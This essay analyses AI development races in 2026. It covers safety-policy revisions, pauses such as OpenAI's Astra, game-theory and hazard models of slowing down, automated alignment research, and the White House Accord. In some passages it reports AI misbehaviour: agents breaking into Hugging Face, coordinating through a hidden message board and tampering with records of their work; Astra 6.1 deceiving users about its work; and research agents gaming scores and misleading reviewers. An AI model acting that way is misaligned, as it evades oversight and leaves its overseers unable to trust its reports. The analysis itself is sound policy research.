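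Competition was one reason Anthropic dropped its promise to pause dangerous AI development. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic (2026) said it also made the change because its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the strongest security measures might need help from governments.

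Some of the people involved had also changed their minds about what a good policy looks like. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary on the change, reports that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the new version, thinks specific commitments were a mistake. The person who led the rewrite had pushed for it for about a year and says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions already let Anthropic revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

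Kaplan's remark is direct evidence that competition influenced the decision, but does not show how much. Anthropic says it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful rivals went ahead. A company also looks better if it blames its rivals than if it says a promise had become too expensive. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research centre, argues that honesty about such limits is better than promises a company won't keep, but warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their policies.

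Developers can also copy their rivals' precautions. Within months of Anthropic publishing its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies, and some companies later built similar filters to block requests for help with biological weapons.

There is less evidence about how much time developers spend on testing. According to the news report *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), OpenAI's April 2025 update relied more on automated tests to speed up product development, although people still did some of the testing. Fortune (2025) reports that the update also made tests of a model's ability to spread disinformation voluntary. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives another reason for the revision, that releasing stronger models safely takes more planning and coordination. Automated tests could help by checking far more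 cases than people can, or they could let a company release a model before anyone has looked at it closely.

### Models that developers held back

Companies have also delayed or limited valuable products despite competition. In 2019 OpenAI held back one of its early GPT models because it considered the model too dangerous, and Anthropic has offered Claude Mythos only to approved organisations (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*).

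The Astra case is better documented. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the company's highest danger level for hacking. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model for risky actions during training and testing.

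OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), the first time it had given any model that rating. The company planned a broad release but reserved the full hacking abilities for a limited group of testers (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*). Astra was out by 4 September, about a month after the pause (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*). Outsiders cannot tell how much the precautions delayed the release without knowing when OpenAI had originally planned it.

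OpenAI had reasons to be careful that had little to do with its rivals' strength. Over the summer, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) links the cautious release to that incident, although OpenAI says Astra was not involved. A developer may become more careful after a recent embarrassing accident, even while competition gets stronger.

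At the end of September, OpenAI decided not to release Astra 6.1 because it was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not tell users about some things it had or hadn't done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within the limits of its task and stopping it from giving up when the work gets difficult. Customers have reason to avoid an agent that misreports its work, so the decision fits the view that markets can reward safety, at least when customers would bear the harm.

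### How to separate competition from other causes

Two companies facing much the same competition can make opposite choices. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI said in August that it was pausing some model work, days after Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Both were preparing to go public at the time. Competition alone can't explain the difference, since the companies had different models and different evidence about them. Competition could still have made both less careful than they would have been without rivals.

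Counting the known cases would not show whether competition makes developers less careful. Companies announce pauses because they make a good impression, while outsiders may never hear about a test that a company skipped. Laws also affect what companies publish. OpenAI wrote its 2026 governance framework partly to show how it meets new rules in California and the European Union, so a stricter document may reflect regulation more than competition.

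Researchers could study this better if they knew when each round of safety testing began and ended, how many people worked on it, and which planned tests the developer dropped. They could then compare rounds during which a rival unexpectedly released a strong model with other rounds. If testing regularly ended sooner when a rival released a model, competition would be the most likely cause, because the release does not make the developer's own model behave any better. Researchers would have to consider misuse separately, because a rival's release can change how much danger the developer's model adds.

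A developer could spend less time on testing without becoming less careful, because testing tools are improving. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes automated attacks on the model's safeguards and a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, too many for people to check by hand in a reasonable time. Suppose a developer cuts testing from 60 days to 20. If it still finds 18 of every 20 serious faults before release, as it used to, better tools probably explain the cut. If it now finds only 12, either it has become less careful or its tools have not kept up with its models. This comparison is possible only if outsiders keep looking for faults after release.

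Changed beliefs are harder to separate from competition, because competition can change what people believe. Someone who badly wants to release a model has a reason to conclude that it is safe. Developers could record their estimates of the danger before they know what their rivals will do, and ask outside experts to make their own estimates from the same evidence. If a company relaxed a rule while both estimates stayed the same, a changed belief about the danger would not explain the decision.

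Some of this information may become public anyway. OpenAI has promised to announce any use of its clause about rivals. Anthropic's risk reports, due every three to six months, are meant to describe gaps between the precautions it takes and those it recommends for the industry. If Anthropic left a gap open for years and blamed its competitors, outsiders could check whether it closed the gap once those competitors improved.

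A new version of the human experiment could test the two pressures more directly. Some participants would race a rival for the prize, while others would try to beat a fixed target that was equally hard to reach. For half of each group, a setback would also wipe out the earnings of another participant, who had no way to affect the result. If people took more risks against a rival than against the target, the difference would be the effect of competition. If they took at least as many risks when someone else's earnings were also at stake, that would suggest they were ignoring the risk to others.

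## Whether extra time makes the technology safer

A race is dangerous only if a slower pace would have been safer, and that depends on what people do with the added time. Amodei argues that the pause that campaigners called for in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have used it well. The models of that time could not act coherently by themselves and were not capable of much deception or hacking, so studying them would have taught researchers little about those dangers.

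By September 2026, models were misbehaving in ways that researchers could study. Chan and colleagues write that in the break-in at Hugging Face, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on hacking tests coordinated through a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with the records of their work. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment research (on making AI act as its designers intend) before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the danger.

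The bacteria comparison can also be used to argue against slowing down now. If researchers can learn far more from today's models than they could from those of 2023, they may learn even more from next year's. Opponents of a pause add that much alignment research also makes models more capable, so it is hard to stop capability research while continuing alignment research. If AI speeds up safety research as much as capability research, a delay could hold back safety work while people keep using models that are already dangerous.

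### State hazard and step hazard

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates two sources of danger, a distinction that goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. State hazard comes from keeping a model in use, so it builds up every month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model, which may behave in ways that nobody has seen before. It depends on how far capability advances, not on how fast. Slower development therefore adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged, so it helps only if developers use the time to improve their safeguards.

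Safety knowledge, *S*, multiplies both hazards by e^(−*S*), so adding 0.69 to *S* halves them. In Gan's calibration, a month of ordinary safety research adds 0.086 to *S*, which lowers both hazards by 8.3 percent from then on. A year adds 1.03 and lowers them by 64 percent.

At full speed, the cumulative hazard is 1.386, which gives a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Suppose the developer pauses for a year at the start of the takeoff, continues its ordinary safety research, and then proceeds at full speed. The hazard after the pause falls to 0.493, about 36 percent of the original level. The year of waiting adds 0.018 of state hazard, for a total of 0.511, which gives a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. If researchers learned nothing during the pause, the hazard after it would stay at 1.386 and the waiting would add 0.028, raising the chance of catastrophe to 76 percent.

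A useless pause does so little harm here because it comes early, while the most advanced model is still fairly safe. Slowing down throughout the takeoff can do much more harm. At full speed, state and step hazard each contribute 0.693, half of the total. If every stage lasted twice as long and nobody learned anything, state hazard would double and step hazard would stay the same, raising the total to 2.079, an 87.5 percent chance of catastrophe. With learning at Gan's rate, the same slowdown would lower the chance to about 43 percent. By the same formulas, the benefit and the harm cancel out if a month of safety research removes about 2.6 percent of later hazard, a little under a third of the assumed rate.

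The case for delay could therefore hold even if safety research is much less productive than estimated. But the 8.3 percent is derived from the AI Futures Project's illustrative 40 percent, and nobody has measured how much a month of real safety research reduces the danger.

The benefit also depends on how fast the takeoff would otherwise be. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which uses the same calibration, another month of delay in an 18-month race lowers cumulative hazard by 0.108 through added knowledge and raises it by 0.026 through longer exposure. Racing firms compare the difference with their threshold for slowing down. In a nine-month takeoff with the same total danger, the added knowledge lowers hazard by about as much, but the longer exposure raises it by 0.064.

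### What developers would do with the time

A developer that pauses training of stronger models can use the freed compute to serve customers or do safety research. Gan assumes that half of ordinary safety learning needs no dedicated compute, because developers learn from watching their models in use. The other half is assumed to have diminishing returns, with doubling it taking four times the compute. The table applies these assumptions to a one-year pause at the start, after which the developer returns to its full-speed path.

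| Use of compute during the pause | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All for customers | 57% |
| 5 percent for safety research, as usual | 40% |
| 55 percent for safety research, including all the compute from capability research | 15% |
| All for safety research | 9% |

A rule that only stopped the training of stronger models would let the developer choose how much of the extra time to spend on safety research, and the developer earns its money from customers, not from that research.

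Extra time can be more valuable when compute is growing. If compute doubles every six months, a developer that waits a year can then match its full-speed progress with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for safety. Gan calculates that if the developer put all of its compute into safety for a year and all of its spare compute after that, the chance of catastrophe would be 8 percent, even if safety research were only 69 percent as productive as assumed. Customers would lose all AI services from the developer for the first two and a half years.

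An extra year or two might still be too little. To keep the hazard of the final model below about 5 percent a month, safety research would have to reduce it by a factor of 57. That would take at least 17 months with all compute devoted to safety. If research were half as productive, it would take at least 34 months, but an 18-month takeoff plus a year's delay would provide only 30.

### If AI speeds up safety research too

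Chan and colleagues accept that AI could speed up safety research as well as the research that makes models more capable. If it made both ten times faster, developers would reach each stage in a tenth of the time, with as much safety knowledge as they would have had without the speedup. They would face the same step hazard and much less state hazard, so the research loop would make the takeoff safer. But if AI made capability research four times faster and safety research only twice as fast, developers would gain half as much safety knowledge on the way to each new stage as they would without AI's help.

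Gan's assumption about safety research tilts the calibration towards delay. During the takeoff, growing compute and better models make capability research 28 times faster, while a fixed share of compute produces the same amount of safety knowledge every month. If safety research sped up too, going at full speed would be less dangerous than the calibration implies.

Delay could still help even with equal acceleration. If a developer stopped training stronger models while its AI systems continued safety research at ten times today's speed, a one-month pause would provide ten months' worth of today's research. The case against delay also requires that researchers soon learn all they can from any one model. Their knowledge would then depend on which models they had studied, not on how long they had studied them. Doubling the length of every stage would again raise the chance of catastrophe to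 87.5 percent, because developers would reach each stage knowing no more and stay there longer.

How much extra time improves safety depends heavily on how long a model remains worth studying and whether what researchers learn from it applies to the next one. If only half the knowledge from an early one-year pause carried over to stronger models, the pause would lower the chance of catastrophe only to 57 percent, instead of to 40 percent.

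This is a reason to save some of the delay for later, when the models available for study are more like the dangerous ones. But those later models are also more dangerous to keep in use. By Gan's formulas, a one-month pause at the start lowers cumulative hazard by 0.112. The same pause after 15 months, when capability is about halfway to its final level, lowers it by only 0.035. Safety research would have to be almost twice as productive by then for the later pause to do as much good as the early one, and the later pause could not undo any harm from the first 15 months.

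### What automated safety researchers have done

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that AI can speed up safety research. Chen and colleagues asked teams of five agents, powered by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, to reduce ten known problems in small models, such as deception, flattery and leaks of private information. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip and used the score to choose its next attempt. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged the small model's general abilities.

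The best methods reduced all ten problems and also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, compared with 20 percent for human researchers.

That comparison gives the agents an advantage. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, whereas the agents' best method was the best of roughly 150. Even so, the agents beat the best human idea in an average of only 6.4 hours, at about $4 an hour in model use. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose the tests, agents find promising methods and people then refine them.

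An early trial on a much stronger model is more relevant to the research loop. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65 percent on a set of automated safety audits, compared with 72 percent for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. A model may therefore be able to help align its successor. But Sonnet 5 was working to improve scores on those same audits, and nobody tested whether the gains would last through extensive further training.

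All these problems had tests that could score a new method quickly. In *Automated alignment researchers*, an earlier Anthropic project with a similarly clear score, nine agents almost matched a model trained on correct answers, at a cost of about $18,000. Dangers that nobody has seen yet have no such tests. Other dangers may appear only after an agent has been working for days, which would make each test slow. In two days, a researcher can test 96 ideas if each test takes half an hour, but only one if the test takes the full two days. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

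Agents can also exploit a score. The agents proposed 1,601 methods, 39 of which involved cheating. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a lucky result, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the winning methods involved cheating, though Chen and colleagues caution that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

### Work that is hard to check

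Much safety research has no quick test. To judge whether a model is deceiving people, for example, researchers need to know what it believes and intends. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could at least recognise a good research proposal. They asked experienced safety researchers to score proposals written by Claude and to discuss their disagreements in pairs. They then kept 92 pairs of proposals that the researchers felt confident about and whose scores differed by at least two points out of five.

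The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences on 60 percent of the pairs. Guessing would average 50 percent, and Baig and colleagues estimate that other human researchers would agree on 77 percent. With so few pairs, each model's score is accurate only to within about 10 percentage points, so the test cannot reliably rank the models. It does suggest that they are worse than experts at this part of the job. Fable 5 did better, at 69 percent, on pairs that addressed different research questions.

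The test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which research would succeed. Estimated agreement among them was only 53 percent before the discussions and the selection of confident judgements. Better models might catch up with the experts, but researchers would still have little firm evidence about which ideas deserve the extra time.

*TASTE* does not show that automated safety research will fail. Agents could test many proposals instead of judging them in advance, at least where a test exists. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that agents could also do a huge amount of work on better ways to evaluate AI research, including methods for detecting models that scheme against their developers. Progress on easy problems would then help with hard ones. But people might trust a flawed result. *Automated alignment is harder than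 you think* (2026) argues that when tasks are hard to supervise, an automated researcher's errors can go undetected because human judgement is flawed too.

Overseeing AI systems may also be getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports tests at the UK AI Security Institute which found that many of the properties that help people oversee these systems are weakening, some faster than expected. If that continues, developers will have to do more safety research with each new model just to maintain the same level of protection.

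On balance, the evidence favours taking some extra time, because current models clearly have faults worth studying and AI agents can already help fix some of them. The evidence does not show how much extra time would be worthwhile. The fast progress so far has been on measurable faults, which may be the ones developers would have fixed anyway.

### How to tell whether safety work keeps pace

A developer could test whether safety work is keeping pace by having one team hide serious faults in a model, such as a habit of sabotaging one rare kind of program, and timing how long another team takes to find and fix them. It could repeat the test with each new model, using its latest AI assistants. Safety work would be keeping pace if the time needed stayed well below the time between models. If new models arrived every three months and the time needed grew from one month to five, safety work would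 be falling behind. Counting solved benchmarks would not settle the question, since researchers can choose benchmarks they know how to solve.

The same experiment could show whether a model remains worth studying. If the safety team found most of the hidden faults in the first month and almost none in the next five, extra time with that model would be worth little. If it was still finding them steadily after six months, a delay would probably improve safety. The hidden faults would need to resemble those that arise in ordinary training, or the team might only get better at finding planted ones.

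Researchers could test whether knowledge carries over from one model to the next by applying an old fix, unchanged, to a new model. Suppose a method prevents 90 percent of one kind of deception in the first model. If it still prevents 85 percent in the next, most of the earlier work is still useful. If it prevents only 40 percent, researchers have to relearn much of what they knew, and a long pause at an early stage would achieve less than the models of delay suggest.

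State hazard needs its own measurement. While a model stays in use without an upgrade, its developer could record how often it attempts a seriously harmful action per million hours of work, including attempts that safeguards stop. If the rate of harmful actions getting past the safeguards fell each month, people would be learning to use the model more safely, and waiting would be less dangerous than a fixed hazard implies. If the rate rose, perhaps because attackers were learning faster than defenders, a delay would have to produce more safety knowledge to be worthwhile.

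## Whether firms that would rather slow down can do so together

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but doubted anyone could enforce such a deal. These are the preferences of players in a stag hunt, a game in which each player wants to cooperate if the others do. Fudenberg and Koh start from these two remarks in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and ask what could still keep such firms racing.

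### When the danger outweighs the profit

In one model, two equal firms improve their technology at the same fixed speed, and each decides when to stop for good. The risk of disaster depends on the more advanced technology, so it lasts until both firms have stopped. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm that stops still earns money from what it has built, but less and less if its rival continues.

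A firm decides whether to continue by comparing the chance of a disaster with how much further development would add to its profits if its rival stood still. If another month would raise all of its future profits by 4 percent, the firm continues when that month carries a 2 percent chance of losing them, but stops when the chance is 5 percent.

In an example adapted from theirs, a firm's own progress raises its profits by 50 percent a year, and its rival's progress lowers them by 25 percent a year. The hazard of disaster starts at 10 percent a year and doubles annually. Each firm continues until the hazard reaches 50 percent, after about 2.3 years. If the two could choose a stopping date together, they would count the harm they do to each other. Their joint progress raises each firm's profits by only 25 percent a year, so they would stop when the hazard reached 25 percent, a year earlier.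 That extra year carries about a 30 percent chance of disaster.

If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race goes no further than a hazard of 50 percent. A firm that stops at that point knows that its rival will notice and stop too, because the rival has nothing to gain from going on alone. Competition still makes both firms stop later than they should.

### When a stop is hard to see

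In practice, a firm may not learn for some time that its rival has stopped. Until it does, it keeps improving its systems, so the firm that stopped loses customers and the danger continues. Each firm would therefore rather stop second. If the delay is long enough, two firms that would both like to stop can keep racing until a disaster happens, because neither gains by stopping alone.

Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which the danger is high enough that both firms should stop. If their unit of time is a year, the hazard rate is 1, which means a 63 percent chance of disaster within a year, and firms discount the future by 10 percent a year. Profits respond to progress as before. Stopping together is worth 10 years of current profit, racing for ever is worth 1.2, and stopping while the rival races on for ever is worth 0.7. An endless race is an equilibrium only if a rival takes more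 than 15 years on average to notice a stop. If the hazard were barely high enough to make stopping worthwhile, that threshold would be about 5 years.

An AI company could hardly hide a halt for that long, since customers would notice the lack of new releases. In this example, slow news would delay a stop but not prevent it. Each firm holds out for a while, hoping the other will give in first, and the expected delay is shorter when news travels faster. News in the model is always true, but a real company could announce a halt and continue in secret, so its rivals would want proof.

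### When a firm doubts that its rival would stop

A firm may also suspect that its rival would never stop, whatever the danger. Fudenberg and Koh treat such a rival as irrational, but it could equally be a company whose investors would not let it stop.

Two willing firms can both stop on an agreed date, or one can stop first and the other can follow once it notices. Faster detection helps the firm that goes first, because it spends less time stopped while its rival continues. It also gives each firm a reason to wait past the agreed date and stop only after seeing its rival stop. The table shows both effects when each firm believes there is an 8.3 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. The payoffs, again in years of current profit, follow from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas.

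| Average time to notice a stop | Stop on the agreed date | Skip the date and wait for proof | Stop first | Race for ever | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 months | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 | Willing firms stop together, or both race |
| 12 months | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 | Both race |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 | One willing firm can lead and the other follow |

Keeping to the agreed date is better than waiting for proof when the delay is 40 months. When the delay is 12 months, waiting for proof is better, so the agreement fails, and stopping first is still worse than racing. A firm gains by stopping first only when the delay falls to about six months.

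Fudenberg and Koh find three zones of trust. When trust is low, willing firms always race. In the middle zone, they may stop together or race, depending on what each expects of the other. When trust is high, two willing firms are unlikely to race for ever. With a six-month delay, a trust level of 8.3 percent is barely inside the high zone, and the probability that the firms race for ever could still be as high as 90 percent. At a trust level of 50 percent, that probability would be below 1 percent.

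Faster detection does harm only when each firm puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop within a narrow range, about 7 to 12 percent with these figures. If the hazard were 0.6 a year instead of 1, the range would be about 34 to 42 percent, because racing would be less dangerous and a firm would need more trust in its rival before it stopped racing. Outside the range, faster detection either helps or makes no difference.

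*Racing to Ruin* also assumes that a firm cannot start again after stopping. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same economists, firms can pause and resume, and the threat of a future race can give both firms a reason to go slowly now. This cooperation is harder to sustain if firms can hide their best models until release, because a firm that cheats has longer to build a lead before its rival can respond. To check on a rival, a firm therefore needs to know about the models the rival uses internally as well as those it sells.

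### What one firm can achieve alone

In *Racing to Ruin*, when two evenly matched firms are racing, one firm stopping does nothing to reduce the danger until the other stops too, which removes it entirely. In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, one of three firms can achieve part of the benefit of a common rule, 27 percent, by cutting its own research to the level the rule would set. If one firm makes a milder cut, reducing research to 10 percent of its compute, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 68 percent. If all three make that cut, it falls to 52 percent.

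When one firm slows down, its rivals do not always follow. Each rival now has better odds of winning, so it has less to gain by hurrying. But the prize also becomes a larger part of what each rival expects to earn, which makes speed more attractive. In Gan's model, rivals follow a small slowdown only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each firm keeps without winning, where *N* is the number of firms. That is three times with three firms and eight times with four. The model's main case is exactly at this threshold, so rivals ignore a small slowdown and respond only to a large one.

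Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. They find that a credible commitment to caution can slow rivals. The earlier invented example suggests one way this could work. With six firms, winning was worth −2 and losing to an equally reckless rival was worth −5, so every firm kept racing. If one rival could commit to precautions that cut its risk of catastrophe from 50 to 20 percent, losing to it would also be worth −2, and the others would have no reason to outrun it. If the precautions cut the risk to 10 percent, the others would rather let it win.

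These results differ because the models make different assumptions about where the danger comes from and what a firm can change. In Gan's model, every firm's AI adds to the danger, so a careful firm can directly remove only its own third. Each firm also devotes a fixed share of its compute to safety, and the prize is always worth having. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms choose how much to spend on safety, and winning can have negative value. The commitment matters there because it makes losing less frightening. In *Racing to Ruin*, it matters because a rival can see a firm stop and stop in return, whereas Gan's firms choose their speeds once and cannot respond later.

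A company can also promise to slow down if others do. Lawfare quotes one leading developer as saying that it would expect to slow down or pause temporarily if others near the frontier verifiably did so. Such a promise could help firms agree on a date. But it only commits a company to act after others have, so if every company makes the same promise, they can all keep it without anyone slowing down.

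### From the employees' letter to Amodei's three steps

In 2026, companies had several chances to do more than offer to slow down. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said developers might have to pace AI so that society had time to protect itself against new capabilities.

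The statement *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July and had more than 1,200 signatures a day later (Fortune, 2026). It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly because it helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, the statement could raise each company's estimate of how likely its rivals are to be willing to stop. The effect is probably modest, because many signatories do not control their employers' plans.

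Schulman also wanted developers to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. A letter of 4 September on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) similarly called on all frontier developers to immediately negotiate a joint pacing framework that outsiders could verify, because AI might advance faster than governments could act.

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed about a week later. It proposes three steps:

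1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step, embedded evaluators, without waiting for others. These evaluators could give a suspicious rival the proof it would want, and Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. But the step does not slow Anthropic's research. Amodei writes that pacing means taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, not halting training.

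The leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within a day, according to Martin's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Their agreement was weak evidence that they meant to slow down, because a company with no such intention would also have reason to agree, since it would gain if its rivals slowed down. Martin also points out that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks fell that week. Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's offering, which is stronger evidence of intent than agreement alone. Anthropic went ahead with its record share sale that autumn.

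### An accord without a speed limit

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It has four layers:

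- controls that monitor what a company's models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the safety deal between Trump and the tech companies is "morally binding". The deal sets no penalties, although its text allows that turning the steps into law may make sense over time. It also does not address how fast companies may develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The deal fell short of the framework that the New York letter had requested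 25 days earlier.

Gan applies his model to the Accord and concludes that it would not slow the race, because each company would gain as much from speed as before. The Accord could still reduce the danger if its audits led companies to do more safety research. The table shows what would happen if every company had to devote a larger share of its compute to safety, which the Accord does not require.

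| Compute used for safety research | Compute that racing firms use for capability research | Chance of catastrophe in a race | Chance under a common rule on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 6% |
| 10% | 59% | 68% | 5% |
| 25% | 75% | 54% | 4% |

Five times as much safety research would be a large improvement, but the firms in the model respond to the lower danger by moving faster. In the last row, they leave no compute for customers. Real companies could not do that, so the model probably exaggerates how much they would speed up.

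The Accord could make a later limit on speed easier to enforce, because an auditor who already has access to a company's systems could also check how much compute it uses for capability research. But the Accord does not require companies to publish audit results, so a company could pass every audit without its rivals learning anything about its pace.

### Amodei's bill and the charge of regulatory capture

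In a June essay, Amodei worried that early policy measures were at least a year behind AI's progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for a law that would bind every frontier developer. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing, and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes this wait as a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

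Unlike the Accord, the waiting period addresses speed directly. If a takeoff involved five such models, the waits would add 10 to 15 months. In Gan's model, a common rule that delays arrival by up to 12 months lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 47 percent at best. Amodei's rule might achieve less, because a developer could use the wait to train the next model without the newest one's help, or avoid it by releasing many small improvements, each below the threshold for "much stronger".

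The proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. Critics had raised similar objections in September. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous and that regulation can change what companies find profitable. But he notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and he objects to letting the industry police itself.

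The charge has some force. If every company waits equally long, the leader keeps its lead. Risk assessments and audits also cost a small newcomer proportionally more than a company with $17 billion in quarterly revenue. But Anthropic accepted embedded evaluators before any law required them, and a waiting period first affects the company that builds a much stronger model before the others. Rivals that did not have to wait could then catch up.

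A rule can protect Anthropic's profits and still make AI safer, so whether Congress should adopt it depends more on the rule's details than on the company's motives. The charge of self-interest would be weaker if a public body set the waiting period and developers well behind the frontier were exempt. It would be stronger if the law required a licence that only the largest companies could afford, or if the companies wrote the standards themselves at the regular meetings the Accord provides for.

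### What competition law allows

Amodei asks for government support partly because he considers some forms of coordination that would help pace development "legally challenging". American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors because companies that agree to hold back supply can raise prices. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of an investigation may deter developers even from beneficial cooperation, such as testing models together or sharing information about dangers. Lawfare calls a coordinated pause the most acute form of this problem.

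Some kinds of cooperation carry less antitrust risk. Gan cites Justice Department guidance that qualifying research ventures and work on common standards are judged under the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits against any harm to competition. A shared test for dangerous hacking skills fits these categories fairly well. An agreement to delay the release of better models by a year looks more like a limit on supply, even if its real purpose is safety. Gan mentions a law firm's view that the Accord's regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns, although the meetings are not about the pace of development.

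Companies would face less legal risk if Congress limited the pace of AI development, because they would not need an agreement with one another to slow down. Congress could instead exempt such agreements from antitrust law, but that would bring back the danger of a cartel.

Antitrust law can explain only part of what happened in 2026, because it doesn't stop a company from slowing down on its own or the government from proposing a limit on the pace of development. The White House brought the companies together in September and chose an agreement without such a limit.

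### What the companies did next

Companies kept introducing new models after the calls for restraint. Meta announced its most capable models in *Muse Wonder* on 12 October. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in mid-November, and by 17 November Artificial Analysis ranked its Astra version second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's chief executive had argued most publicly for a slower pace, and two months later the company had the top-ranked model.

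A model release in November does not make Amodei a hypocrite or show that pacing failed. His September essay says progress would still seem fast, and no company had promised to release fewer models. The release may also reflect decisions made months before. To tell whether a company had slowed down, outsiders would need to know how much compute it was using for capability research before and after September.

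OpenAI held back twice, in the Astra pause in August and in its decision not to release Astra 6.1, but both times it was responding to faults or dangers in its own models. These decisions are therefore weak evidence of whether it would slow down to keep to a pace shared with other firms.

The August pause was also a small test of whether rivals follow. Anthropic, which had just said it did not need to slow down, did not announce a matching pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm follows only when it thinks the danger outweighs its own gain from continuing. Anthropic may have thought the danger lay in OpenAI's models or safeguards, or it may have expected the pause to be short. One partial pause is too little evidence to tell these explanations apart from a refusal ever to follow.

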